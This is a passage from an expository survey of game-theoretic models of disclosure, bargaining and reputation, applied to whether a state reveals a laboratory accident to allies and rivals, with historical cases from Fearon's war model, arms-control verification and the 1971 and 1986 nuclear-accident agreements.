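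Receivers did less well. In the game of one-sided discipline, 92 percent of messages were true, but the receiver whose interests opposed the sender's acted on only 17 percent of them. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers focused on their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other audience. Receivers improved with practice, but a rival state could easily dismiss a true public warning because the sender has lied to it in private.

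### Public and private reports of severity

When severity is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, the forum can also affect how precise a credible report is. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) shows that a sender speaking in public acts as if it faced one receiver whose preferences lie between those of the two real ones. In the paper's main example, that receiver's bias is the average of the two real receivers' biases.

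Suppose the ally wants to restrict trade by 0.2 more than the sender would like, while the rival, which studies the same virus, wants to slow its research by 0.2 less than the sender would like. As before, a bias of 0.2 means the sender can credibly use only two messages in private, which avoid 27 percent of the loss from hearing nothing. In public, the biases cancel if the sender cares equally about both responses, so it can credibly report an exact figure. If it cares three times as much about the ally's response, the weighted bias is 0.1 and it can again use only two messages in public, but these avoid 63 percent of the loss.

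Public talk works best when the audiences are biased in opposite directions. But if one receiver has no bias and the other has a bias of 0.5, the sender can tell the first everything in private but can tell the pair nothing in public. Goltsman and Pavlov find that combining public and private messages often conveys more than using either alone. A government could publish a broad severity level, which commits it to one story, and then brief each neighbour on the details. If the receivers must decide together, for example by voting on whether to reopen their borders, public messages may be enough. *Going Public* (2026) finds that in collective decisions they can produce every outcome that private ones can.

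### Looking strong to an ally and weak to a rival

Two audiences also complicate the decision when the sender can prove its news. The records of an accident often show how advanced the experiments were. An ally that helps pay for the virus programme may be impressed, while a rival may decide to sabotage it.

Wagenhofer (1990), in *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent*, studies a firm with this difficulty. Good news raises the firm's value to investors, but if the news is good enough, an opponent such as a competitor takes an action that harms the firm. Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, restates the model in a form easy to apply to the laboratories.

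Suppose a programme's level runs from 0 (primitive) to 1 (very advanced), with every value equally likely. The sender's payoff is its ally's estimate of the level, minus 0.4 if the rival sabotages the programme. The rival does so if its own estimate is 0.5 or higher. In one equilibrium, the sender stays silent if its level is below 0.38 or between 0.50 and 0.78.

| True level | Payoff from proof | Payoff from silence | The state |
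|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.38 | stays silent |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 | proves its level |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.38 | stays silent |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.38 | proves its level |

The average level of the silent states is 0.38, so the rival does not sabotage them. States with primitive programmes stay silent to hide their level from the ally, and those with fairly advanced programmes stay silent to hide theirs from the rival. Without the primitive programmes in the silent group, silence would indicate an advanced programme and lead to sabotage, and without the fairly advanced ones, the ally would have a much lower estimate of a silent state's level. The most advanced states disclose because they gain more from the ally's support than they lose from sabotage.

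Full disclosure, with both audiences assuming the worst about silence, is also an equilibrium, as it always is in Wagenhofer's model. These numbers also produce a third equilibrium with much less silence, so the model allows concealment but doesn't predict how much there will be. The model also assumes that the rival tolerates a fairly high risk of an advanced programme before resorting to sabotage. About 42 percent of the silent states are above its threshold, and a rival that would act on a one-in-three chance of an advanced programme would sabotage them all. The advanced states would then gain nothing from silence.

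Suijs adds a fixed cost of disclosure, like the one in Verrecchia's model, and full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium, however small the cost. A cost of 0.1 by itself kept only states with grades below 0.2 silent. If the rival also acts at 0.55 and does damage of 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which no state discloses anything. But a rival that threatens enough damage can lead weak states to disclose. If it sabotages silent states too, at a loss to them of 0.8, and its threshold is 0.5, states with primitive programmes disclose, at a cost of 0.1, to prove that they are primitive. Only states with grades between 0.5 and 0.7 stay silent.

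All this requires the ally to reward strength and the rival to punish it. If the rival preyed on weak programmes instead, the sender would want to look strong to both, and ordinary unraveling would follow. (Later models of bargaining ask when a state hides a weakness from an opponent.)

### When the opponent has to decide whether to join

Darrough and Stoughton (1990), in *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game*, studied a firm whose opponent is not yet in the market. According to Orhun (2011), in *Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor*, the firm's private news is either favourable or unfavourable, and both a potential entrant and the financial market respond to what the firm discloses. The entrant either enters or stays out.

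For states, let the entrant be a rival deciding whether to start its own virus programme. Half of all existing programmes are advanced and half are ordinary. The ally's support is worth 60 to the sender if the ally is sure the sender's programme is advanced, and proportionally less if it is unsure. A competing programme reduces the sender's payoff by 70.

| How likely an advanced programme must be before the rival joins | What senders do |
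|---|---|
| 30 percent | Ordinary programmes prove that they are ordinary |
| 70 percent | All can stay silent |
| The rival is unable to join | Advanced programmes prove that they are advanced |

In the first row, if every sender stayed silent, the rival would enter and each sender would get −40 (30 − 70). An ordinary programme gets 0 by proving that it is ordinary, so it does, and observers can then infer that any silent programme is advanced. In the second row, the rival stays out if every sender is silent, and each gets 30. Proof would give an advanced programme −10 and an ordinary one 0, so neither discloses. In the last row, the ally is the only audience, and an advanced programme gets 60 by proving that it is advanced.

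Disclosure is therefore least likely when joining the race is hard but possible. *Industry Entry Barriers and Voluntary Disclosure* cites both 1990 models and predicts the same U-shape for firms. If the pattern also holds for states, they will be least likely to tell rivals about accidents with a technology that only a few of those rivals could copy, at great expense.

Feltham and Xie (1992), in *Voluntary financial disclosure in an entry game with continua of types*, extend Darrough and Stoughton's model to news that can be good or bad to any degree and to entrants that may privately know their own cost of entry. They trace partial disclosure to the same conflict between impressing investors and discouraging competitors. In Orhun's variant, where a firm needs loans, the firm with the worst prospects and the firm whose market most attracts entrants can both stay silent, the first to mislead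 its lenders and the second to mislead the entrant.

There is some experimental evidence for this kind of concealment. Ackert, Church and Sankar (1998), in *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition*, report that King and Wallin tested a setting with investors and an opponent in 1995 and found partial disclosure, as Wagenhofer's model predicts. But King and Wallin had fixed the opponent's behaviour in advance, so the test shows how senders respond to a predictable opponent.

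### When a rival holds back

An accident is usually bad news about a programme, and it may make a rival more cautious or more ambitious, depending largely on whether the rival thinks the same thing could happen to it. Ackert and colleagues tested a model that Sankar had published in 1995, in which two firms choose how much to produce and each earns less when the other produces more. One firm may learn a production cost that applies either to both firms or only to itself.

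Output can stand for the size of a virus programme, and cost for the danger of running one. The price in the experiment was 20 minus total output. If both sides expect a cost of 4, the rival produces 5.3 units. If it learns that both sides' costs are 6, it cuts back to 4.7. If it learns that the sender's cost is 6 but its own is still 4, it expands to 6 units because it expects a weaker competitor. If it learns the sender's cost is 6 but doesn't know its own, it cuts back only if it thinks its own is more likely than not to be 6 as well.

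So a state has reason to disclose a failure in a filter that both countries use, and to conceal one caused by its own careless technicians. It also has reason to blame the filter when the technicians were at fault. A rival will suspect this, and may also believe that its own staff are more careful. Handing over the broken filter would help, since the rival could then test its own filters.

The experiment supports only the predictions about shared costs. Among business and economics students, senders disclosed bad news about a shared cost more often than good news. Rivals cut production when they learned that the cost was at its highest and raised it when they learned that the cost was at its lowest. When the cost affected only the sender, neither disclosure nor the rival's output followed the predicted pattern. The evidence that shared danger makes a competitor hold back is therefore better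 than the evidence that a sender's private trouble makes the competitor expand.

For states, even the first result depends on whom an accident would harm and when. A firm pays its own high costs, but a government may expect a leak from its laboratory to harm mostly other people, or to happen after its leaders have retired. In either case, learning that the technology is unsafe gives it little reason to slow down. The warning may also reveal how far ahead the sender is, which in Ding's 2026 model can make a rival speed up.

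A government that cannot predict how its rival will react may say nothing. In *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022), firms dislike risk and are unsure what their audience wants. Some stay silent because silence makes their payoff depend less on the audience's preferences. More risk-averse firms disclose less, but firms disclose more when their audience is more risk-averse.

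## From 1995: hiding weakness in a crisis

A leak that keeps part of an army on quarantine duty is most dangerous to the sender when a neighbour is already making demands. In the models of two audiences, the rival either seized the disputed valley or left it alone. Governments usually bargain first, and what each will accept depends on what it could get by fighting.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why such bargaining ever fails. War is costly, so both sides should prefer to agree on a division beforehand. If two people can fight over $100 at even odds and a fight costs each of them $20, each expects $30 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments fight anyway. They have private information about their strength or resolve and gain by misrepresenting it, or they cannot commit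 to keeping a bargain once the balance of power has shifted.

### A single offer

Suppose the valley is worth 1 and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The sender normally wins with probability 0.5, so it expects 0.4 from a war. After an accident it wins with probability 0.3 and expects 0.2. The rival doesn't know whether there has been an accident. It offers the sender a share of the valley, and the sender accepts or fights.

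Any sender accepts an offer of 0.4, which leaves the rival with 0.6. Only a sender weakened by an accident accepts 0.2, which leaves the rival with 0.8. A sender that has had no accident rejects 0.2 and fights, and the rival gets 0.4. If the rival puts the chance of an accident at q, offering 0.2 gives it an expected 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q), which exceeds 0.6 when q is above one half.

| What the rival believes | Its offer | A weakened sender gets | A healthy sender gets | Chance of war |
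|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of an accident | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 60% chance of an accident | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4, by fighting | 40% |
| Certain of an accident | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0 |

When suspicion is low, a weakened sender gets 0.2 more by hiding its weakness than by disclosing it. This difference is the inference cost, I. When suspicion is high, the rival risks making a low offer, which leads to war only if the sender is not weakened.

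The war destroys 0.2, and in this game the rival bears the whole loss, because a healthy sender gets 0.4 whether it fights or receives the higher offer. A healthy sender therefore has no reason to make an effort to prove its health, even if it could. This is because the rival makes the only offer. If the two sides equally split the 0.2 that peace saves, a sender that proved its health would get 0.5.

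More generally, the rival gambles once q exceeds C/(C + D), where C is the two sides' combined cost of war and D is the fall in the sender's chance of winning.

| C | D | The rival gambles once q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |

Help (H) changes the outcome most when suspicion is already high, because a weakened sender whose rival will offer 0.2 anyway loses nothing by admitting the accident. If q is 60 percent and admission brings help worth 0.1, then in equilibrium a third of weakened senders admit their accidents, the rival makes the high offer after half of all silences, and the chance of war falls from 40 percent to 20 percent. If help is worth 0.2 or more, every weakened sender discloses, so the rival can infer that a silent sender is healthy, and there is no war.

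Fearon proves that costless announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war, provided that the side making the demand doesn't randomise. The unknown in his game is the cost of war rather than the odds of winning, but the reasoning also applies to a sender announcing its strength, because every sender would say whatever brought the better offer. Costly actions can be more convincing. A healthy sender might hold a large exercise that an army on quarantine duty could not manage, although Fearon warns that such signals can themselves raise the risk of war.

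His main example of hidden capabilities is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff, who knew much more about both armies, gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan would have spoiled it. Japan was hiding strength rather than weakness, so the case supports the general mechanism better than its application to accidents.

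Fearon also reports some evidence against his own account. If hidden capabilities often mattered, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should have become less confident of winning, but he knew of no crisis in which this clearly happened. Leaders did often revise their views of an opponent's resolve. A rival may therefore infer an accident more readily from physical evidence, such as dead cattle, than from the way a government bargains.

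*War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, too, the rival makes the same offer every time at 60 percent suspicion, and whether war follows depends on a fact it can't observe.

### Keeping a rival guessing

Fearon takes the private information as given. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, start with two states that have no secrets and let them invest in arms before they bargain. Across a large class of models, each state has reason to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. This suggests that the secrecy that hides an accident is usually in place before the accident happens. For example, a government that let its rival count its soldiers every month could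 not hide the ones it had sent to guard a quarantine line.

Silence protects a weak state only if some strong states are silent too. Baliga and Sjöström explain why a strong state might stay silent, using a model of a small power that refuses arms inspections. Proof of advanced weapons could deter an attack, but it could also convince the big power that it faces a reckless leader who might pass the weapons to terrorists. If that fear is strong enough, the model has an equilibrium in which nobody reveals anything, as well as one in which everybody reveals everything.

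Ambiguity can even benefit both sides, because a small power that must show it is unarmed has a strong incentive to arm. By the same reasoning, a state that had to report every accident that weakened it might keep a larger army as insurance.

### Pretending to be weaker

In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to deter American forces from advancing through North Korea, yet it moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country in secret. The American command estimated their number at 70,000 at most and launched an offensive, which the Chinese defeated. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains why a strong state can want to look weak during a crisis. Looking strong brings a better bargain, but looking weak leaves the opponent unprepared if bargaining fails.

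In the model, a state makes a demand, and its opponent can mobilise extra forces if it rejects the demand. Suppose mobilising costs the opponent 0.15 and lowers the state's chance of winning by 0.25 if the state is strong but only by 0.05 if it is weak. The opponent then gains from mobilising only if it thinks the state is more likely strong than weak. A strong state therefore sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one, accepting a worse bargain for a chance of catching the opponent unmobilised.

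Slantchev finds that a larger benefit from surprise can make strong states feign weakness less often. If an opponent's mobilisation lowered a strong state's chance of winning by 0.35 instead of 0.25, the opponent would mobilise once it saw a one-third chance that it faced a strong state, which leaves less room to deceive it.

A state might therefore exaggerate an accident if it expected to fight and thought its rival would relax. In the valley example, suppose a healthy sender announces that a leak has crippled its army. The rival believes this, offers 0.2 and leaves its reserves at home, which raises the sender's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6. The sender refuses the offer and expects 0.5 from war, compared with 0.4 from the best offer it could have received. A rival that understands this will distrust reports of a severe accident during a crisis. Virus samples would not remove the doubt,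 since they can prove a leak but not how many soldiers are busy with it. A sender that wanted peace would have much less reason to exaggerate, unless the extra help was worth more than the concessions.

States may also hide real weakness for tactical reasons. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have often found ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without much sacrifice. Coe and Vaynman, whose model comes next, cite Lindsey's work to explain that states may still hide their capabilities because the opponent would adapt. If a warning about the leak reveals which garrison has left its post, the sender's chance of winning might fall from 0.3 to 0.2. The rival would then offer only 0.1, and disclosure would reduce the sender's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.2.

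### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a theory of arms control on this problem. One state promises not to arm and another monitors it. Under their transparency requirement, monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it. Under their security requirement, monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

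Suppose that a secret weapons effort costs 2 per period and succeeds with probability 0.2, that success is worth 160 to the cheater, and that the end of the deal costs it 50. The deal ends if the effort succeeds or if monitors detect it, which they do with probability t. Ignoring discounting, the state complies if

50 × [0.2 + 0.8t] ≥ 0.2 × 160 − 2,

so t must be at least 0.5. If spies and satellites achieve that, a deal needs no inspectors. If they don't, the state has to open its sites. But if inspectors able to detect cheating 40 percent of the time would already learn enough to make an attack attractive, no level of access satisfies both requirements. Without the security problem, Coe and Vaynman prove, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

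They find the problem in three different settings. In the first, between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted the inspections needed to limit armies and air forces because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried about rivals seeing this weakness, but also about what France would think of Britain's promise to defend it.

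Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and their intelligence agencies were not surprised by the lack of direct evidence because Iraq was so good at concealment. The 2003 invasion closely resembles the rival's gamble in the valley, with weapons in place of an accident.

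This account conflicts with the usual view, which Baliga and Sjöström share, that Iraq stayed ambiguous to deter its enemies. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence that the motive was to deter Iran. The list of obstructed sites also fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation better. But Baliga and Sjöström cite a report that Saddam refused to remove all doubt because he feared encouraging an attack, and he could have had both motives.

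The third setting shows that better design can ease the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used more limited inspections, including a sensor at a production plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Sealed sensors on laboratory filters would have the same advantage.

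Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the problem worst. They classify 24 technologies, some in more than one period, by whether outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more other secrets when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
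|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, tanks, aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Anti-satellite weapons illustrate the bottom right cell. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit them. Any spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Close inspection might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration thought it would expose secrets that were too valuable. The only agreement in that cell, the Biological Weapons Convention, had major verification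 problems.

The pattern covers far more cases than Coe and Vaynman's three settings, but some cells contain few cases, and the classification involves judgement. The two accounts also differ over why a missile freeze failed in 1964 while similar talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had become easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union had moved them into silos while its space rockets still used open launch pads. Both changes probably helped, since satellite photographs are of little use if missiles and space rockets look alike.

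Virus laboratories belong in the bottom right cell, and Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up there too. For such technologies they recommend agreements about behaviour instead of possession, because outsiders can observe the effects of an action. Outsiders could observe the effects of a leak that crosses a border, but they would again need access to confirm one that stays inside the laboratory.

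### When weakness matters less

A quarantine may last only six weeks. If the rival needs three months to prepare an attack, it cannot exploit the weakness, and D is close to zero. But if it can attack in time, a brief weakness may be more dangerous than a long one. In Fearon's model of shifting power, a state that is about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep its concessions once it has. Suppose the sender's chance of winning will return from 0.3 to 0.5 after one period. It can offer the rival the whole valley for that period, but after recovering it will take back as much as it can, leaving the rival with 0.4. A war now is worth 0.6 to the rival. With a discount factor of 0.9, the concession is worth only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.46, so the rival attacks. It would accept the concession only if the discount factor were two-thirds or less, meaning that the weakness would last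 for a large part of the time the rival cares about.

In this case openness causes a war that secrecy would have prevented. The sender could avoid the war by making a permanent concession, such as giving up the high ground that makes the valley defensible, but few governments would do that over a cattle virus. A warning can also reveal that the sender is growing stronger, for example through an advanced weapons programme, and give the rival a reason to attack before the programme matures. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to states racing to build superintelligent AI and treats the commitment problem as the more serious.

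A sender whose weakness is temporary can also delay its warning until the weakness has passed. Once its soldiers are back in their barracks, admitting the leak no longer weakens its bargaining position. Fearon's argument therefore implies that late warnings should be more common than permanent silence, although a warning that arrives after six weeks does little to protect the neighbour's herds.

Retaliation weakens the argument further. A leaking filter does not disable missiles, and a state that can still destroy its attacker's cities has lost little bargaining power. Even if the accident reduces the sender's chance of winning by 0.2, a rival that expects a war to cost it 0.8 instead of 0.1 will gamble only when at least 82 percent sure of an accident. The risk of war nearly disappears, but the sender still has a motive to conceal the accident, because in the model a rival that knows of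 it still offers 0.2 instead of 0.4.

Many rivals have nothing to gain from an attack. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish doves, which never attack, hawks, which attack whatever they learn, and opportunists, which attack only if they think the other side is weak. News of an accident changes only the behaviour of opportunists. If the sender thinks there is a one in four chance that its rival is an opportunist, the expected loss from disclosure in the valley example falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and fairly modest help would outweigh it. For two neighbours that trade cattle and have no valley in dispute, the expected loss is that low or lower. A general staff that plans for the worst case may still treat every neighbour as an opportunist and advise the government to say nothing.

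## From 2002: reputations for honesty and repeated notification

A government that hides an accident may later need its rival to believe it. The models described so far treat each accident as a single encounter and take the penalty, F, as given. If two states expect to exchange warnings for decades, each can impose the penalty itself by refusing to cooperate with the other after catching it hiding an accident.

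### What the future is worth

Suppose that two states have a notification regime worth V a year to each of them, after subtracting what their own reports cost them. An honest report costs the sender C, which is S + I − H in the earlier notation. If the sender hides an accident, its rival finds out with probability d and ends the regime for good from the following year. With a discount factor of δ, the lost years are worth δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1 − δ). The sender therefore reports honestly if

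C ≤ dδV / (1 − δ).

This is the baseline condition with the value of the regime's future in place of F. Suppose C is 10 and V is 1, so the loss from one honest report equals the value of ten years of the regime. If d is 0.2, the future must be worth 50, which requires a discount factor of about 0.98. If d is 0.5, it must be worth only 20, and a discount factor of 0.95 is enough.

| Chance of discovery (d) | Discount factor needed if V = 1 | Discount factor needed if V = 5 |
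|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

A state with a discount factor of 0.98 values a benefit ten years away at 82 percent of the same benefit today. Few ministers look that far ahead. A minister who has a 10 percent chance of losing office each year, and does not care what happens afterwards, has a discount factor of at most 0.9. If V is 1, such a minister will hide the accident even if discovery is certain.

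Repetition makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to hide its accidents, there is no disclosure regime to protect, so silence is also an equilibrium. The threat to end the regime forever is also somewhat doubtful, because once a hidden accident is discovered, both states would do better to forgive and start again. A state that expects forgiveness has less to fear from being caught.

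### Punishing the innocent

The condition assumes that only a guilty state is caught. In practice, governments have imperfect monitoring, meaning they see only noisy signs of whether the other side kept its promise. If cattle near the border fall ill, the virus may have come from the laboratory or from wild deer.

Suppose a state that hides an accident faces an accusation with probability 0.5, and an honest state faces a false one in 2 percent of years. If both states always report honestly, every accusation is false, and both governments can work this out. The rival has to suspend the regime anyway. If it let accusations pass because it trusted the sender, the sender could hide accidents without penalty and would soon start doing so.

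Edward Green and Robert Porter showed this for cartels in 1984. The firms in their model have agreed to restrict output but see only the market price, so they cannot tell secret cheating from weak demand. In equilibrium no firm cheats, but whenever weak demand pushes the price low enough, the firms fight a price war of fixed length before cooperating again.

The length of the punishment matters because innocent states bear it. The table uses C = 10, V = 5 and a discount factor of 0.99. The last two columns compare the regime's value with its value if there were no false accusations.

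| False accusations per year | Shortest suspension that keeps states honest | Value left with that suspension | Value left if suspension is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 years | 91% | 34% |
| 5% | 6 years | 78% | 17% |
| 10% | 11 years | 49% | 9% |
| 15% | 52 years | 14% | 6% |

A suspension longer than the shortest effective one adds no benefit, because the shorter one already keeps states honest. If the rate of false accusations exceeds about 16 percent, no suspension is long enough to work. False accusations narrow the gap between honest and dishonest states' risk of suspension. They also make the regime less valuable, so a state that hides an accident has less to lose.

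In 1990, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti gave a general method for solving such games. They split any equilibrium into the players' current actions and the future payoffs that follow each possible piece of evidence, which must themselves come from equilibria. They also showed that when evidence comes in fine gradations, the best equilibria need only the most extreme future payoffs available. A notification regime might therefore not need a sliding scale of sanctions. States could ignore weak evidence and reserve a serious suspension for strong evidence.

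Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed in 1994 that sufficiently patient players can come close to full cooperation despite the noise, if the evidence distinguishes one player's cheating from another's. The suspected player then compensates the others, so the punishment transfers value instead of destroying it. In the example with 2 percent false accusations, a payment of 21 for each accusation deters hiding because it raises the expected loss from hiding by just over 10. An honest state pays about 0.4 a year on average, and receives about as much if its rival is subject to the same rule.

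This requires evidence that points to one state. A strain that only one laboratory keeps would provide it, but sick cattle between two laboratories that study the same virus would not. The accused state must also agree to pay, and its government may refuse if its voters would see the payment as a confession.

### Credibility built in order to spend it

All of this depends on an open-ended future. If a treaty expires in ten years, nobody can punish a state for what it hides in the last year. Both states will therefore hide accidents that year, which removes the reason to disclose them in the ninth year, and so on back to the first. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, re-examined a well-known game of this kind and found that a little doubt about the players' payoffs can restore the value of a reputation. In a notification regime, there might be a small chance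 that the sender is a state that always warns, whatever the consequences. An ordinary state then gains by imitating such a state, at least until the treaty is close to expiring.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied communication in which the receiver does not know the sender's motives. A sender becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. A hostile sender may do this too, and then exploit that credibility when the stakes are high enough.

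Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the sender is friendly and always truthful, and a 40 percent chance that it is hostile. A small accident happens first and a large one later. A hostile sender gains 10 from deceiving the rival about the small accident and 100 from deceiving it about the large one, which is discounted to 80 at the time of the small one. The rival learns the truth after each accident and never again believes a sender that lied. It relies on a statement only if it is at least 75 percent sure the statement is true.

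In equilibrium, half of the hostile senders lie about the small accident, and the other half tell the truth and wait for the large one. If they all told the truth, the rival would still put the chance of a friendly sender at 60 percent after a truthful report and would ignore the sender's word in the large accident, so a hostile sender would gain nothing by waiting. If they all lied, a truthful report would prove that the sender was friendly, and each hostile sender would do better to wait. When half of them lie, a truthful report raises the rival's estimate to 75 percent, and the rival then relies on the sender's word in the large accident one time in eight, which makes waiting worth exactly as much as lying early.

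If hiding the small accident had been worth 40 instead of 10, the rival would have relied on a truthful sender half the time. If it had been worth more than 80, five in eight hostile senders would have lied early. If more of them had lied, the rival would have ignored every statement about the small accident, and lying early would have gained nothing. With five in eight lying, a truthful report would have raised the rival's confidence to 80 percent, enough for it to rely on the sender every time. A government therefore earns more trust by admitting an accident it badly wanted to hide than by reporting a string of trivial ones.

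### Whose reputation it is

Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, applied reputations for honesty to disputes between states. In Sartori's theory, a state caught bluffing loses the ability to persuade others in later disputes, so it often tells the truth about issues that matter less to it in order to be believed about those that matter more. (Sartori notes that the article's mathematics contains typos, and refers readers to the appendix of her book.)

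The theory adds the value of being believed to V. A state cannot prove that no accident has happened, but a state with an honest record can deny a false rumour and be believed. If false rumours arise in 5 percent of years and each believed denial prevents a beef ban that would cost 30, the record is worth 1.5 a year, even if the rival never has an accident to report.

Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, also explain credibility by the future gains from a reputation for honesty. They compare cases where the reputation belongs to the country with cases where it belongs to the leader. If it belongs to the leader, citizens have a reason to remove a leader caught bluffing, because doing so restores their country's credibility. The leader knows this and has more to lose from a bluff. Diplomacy should therefore work better for leaders who are accountable at home.

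The minister in the earlier example has a discount factor of 0.9 and values the regime's future at 9. If exposure would also lead to dismissal, which the minister counts as a loss of 30, hiding an accident carries an expected loss of 19.5 when d is 0.5. An honest report carries a loss of 10, so the minister now reports. But citizens may also dismiss a minister for letting the accident happen. If that risk adds 15 to the loss from reporting, the minister goes back to hiding. Accountability therefore encourages disclosure only if citizens punish the concealment much more than the accident.

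The two views predict different behaviour after a change of government. If reputations belong to leaders, a new president can reveal an accident that the last one hid without harming their own reputation. If reputations belong to states, the new president would bear the damage from the disclosure and so has a reason to keep the secret.

War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* supports the second view by citing the reasoning of Saddam Hussein. He thought the United States would not accept heavy casualties to remove him because, under three presidents, it had withdrawn from Lebanon in 1983, chosen not to go on to Baghdad in 1991, left Somalia in 1993 and been cautious over Kosovo in 1999. This is one ruler's judgement about resolve, though, and honesty may work differently. A rival may well trust a new leader's word more than the last one's but still doubt that the ministries will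 tell the new leader the truth.

### Two agreements on nuclear accidents

In 1971, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. According to the U.S. Department of State's account, it grew out of discussions, held alongside the talks on limiting strategic arms, in which both sides showed concern about accidental war. In 1986, five months after Chernobyl, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident*.

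| | 1971 agreement | 1986 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and the Soviet Union | Now 132 states and four international organisations |
| Must report | A possible detonation, unidentified objects on warning systems or interference with those systems, if it could create a risk of nuclear war; planned missile launches beyond national territory towards the other side | Accidents at reactors and other listed facilities or activities, if radioactive material may cross a border and matter for safety there |
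| May report | Other unexplained nuclear incidents | Other nuclear accidents, including those with weapons |
| If the parties disagree | Consultations | Negotiation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out |

The 1971 agreement has no inspectors or penalties, but states hardly need them to report a possible detonation. A state that said nothing about a stray nuclear explosion might be destroyed in the war that followed, so the help (H), meaning the damage avoided, far exceeds what the state loses by giving a warning. The agreement also has unlimited duration, so there is no known last round. Notices of missile launches give the two sides regular practice, and each can check the other's notices with its own radar. By Sobel's reasoning, such notices earn little trust for times when telling the truth would harm the sender, though they keep both sides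 in the habit of listening.

Neither side is publicly known to have used the agreement to notify the other of a possible detonation. The nearest case came in October 1986, when a fire on the Soviet missile submarine K-219 in the Atlantic killed three people. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported at the time that Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan about it two hours before the Soviet news agency did. Moscow assured the White House that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental launch or contamination. If those assurances were accurate, the agreement did not require a warning. Reagan offered help, and the White House praised the quick notice.

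The National Security Archive (2016), which published the Politburo's discussion of the accident, attributes this openness to the damage that secrecy over Chernobyl had done to the Soviet image, and to preparations for a summit that both leaders considered a top priority. In the model's terms, V was unusually high that month. But the American navy could hardly have missed a burning submarine in the Atlantic, so d was close to 1 and Moscow had little to gain from silence. The case shows that a government can change its behaviour within months of a damaging concealment, under the same leader. It is weaker evidence of what Moscow would have done about an accident that nobody else could see. A year later, the two governments signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), which gave them another channel for such messages.

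Under the 1986 Convention, a state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any country that an accident may affect. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own measurements. Some of the terms make reporting more attractive. A state can provide details in confidence, which lowers I, and a companion convention on assistance, adopted at the same session, raises H. Fallout that crosses a border also raises d, so the Convention mostly requires states to report what their neighbours would eventually find out.

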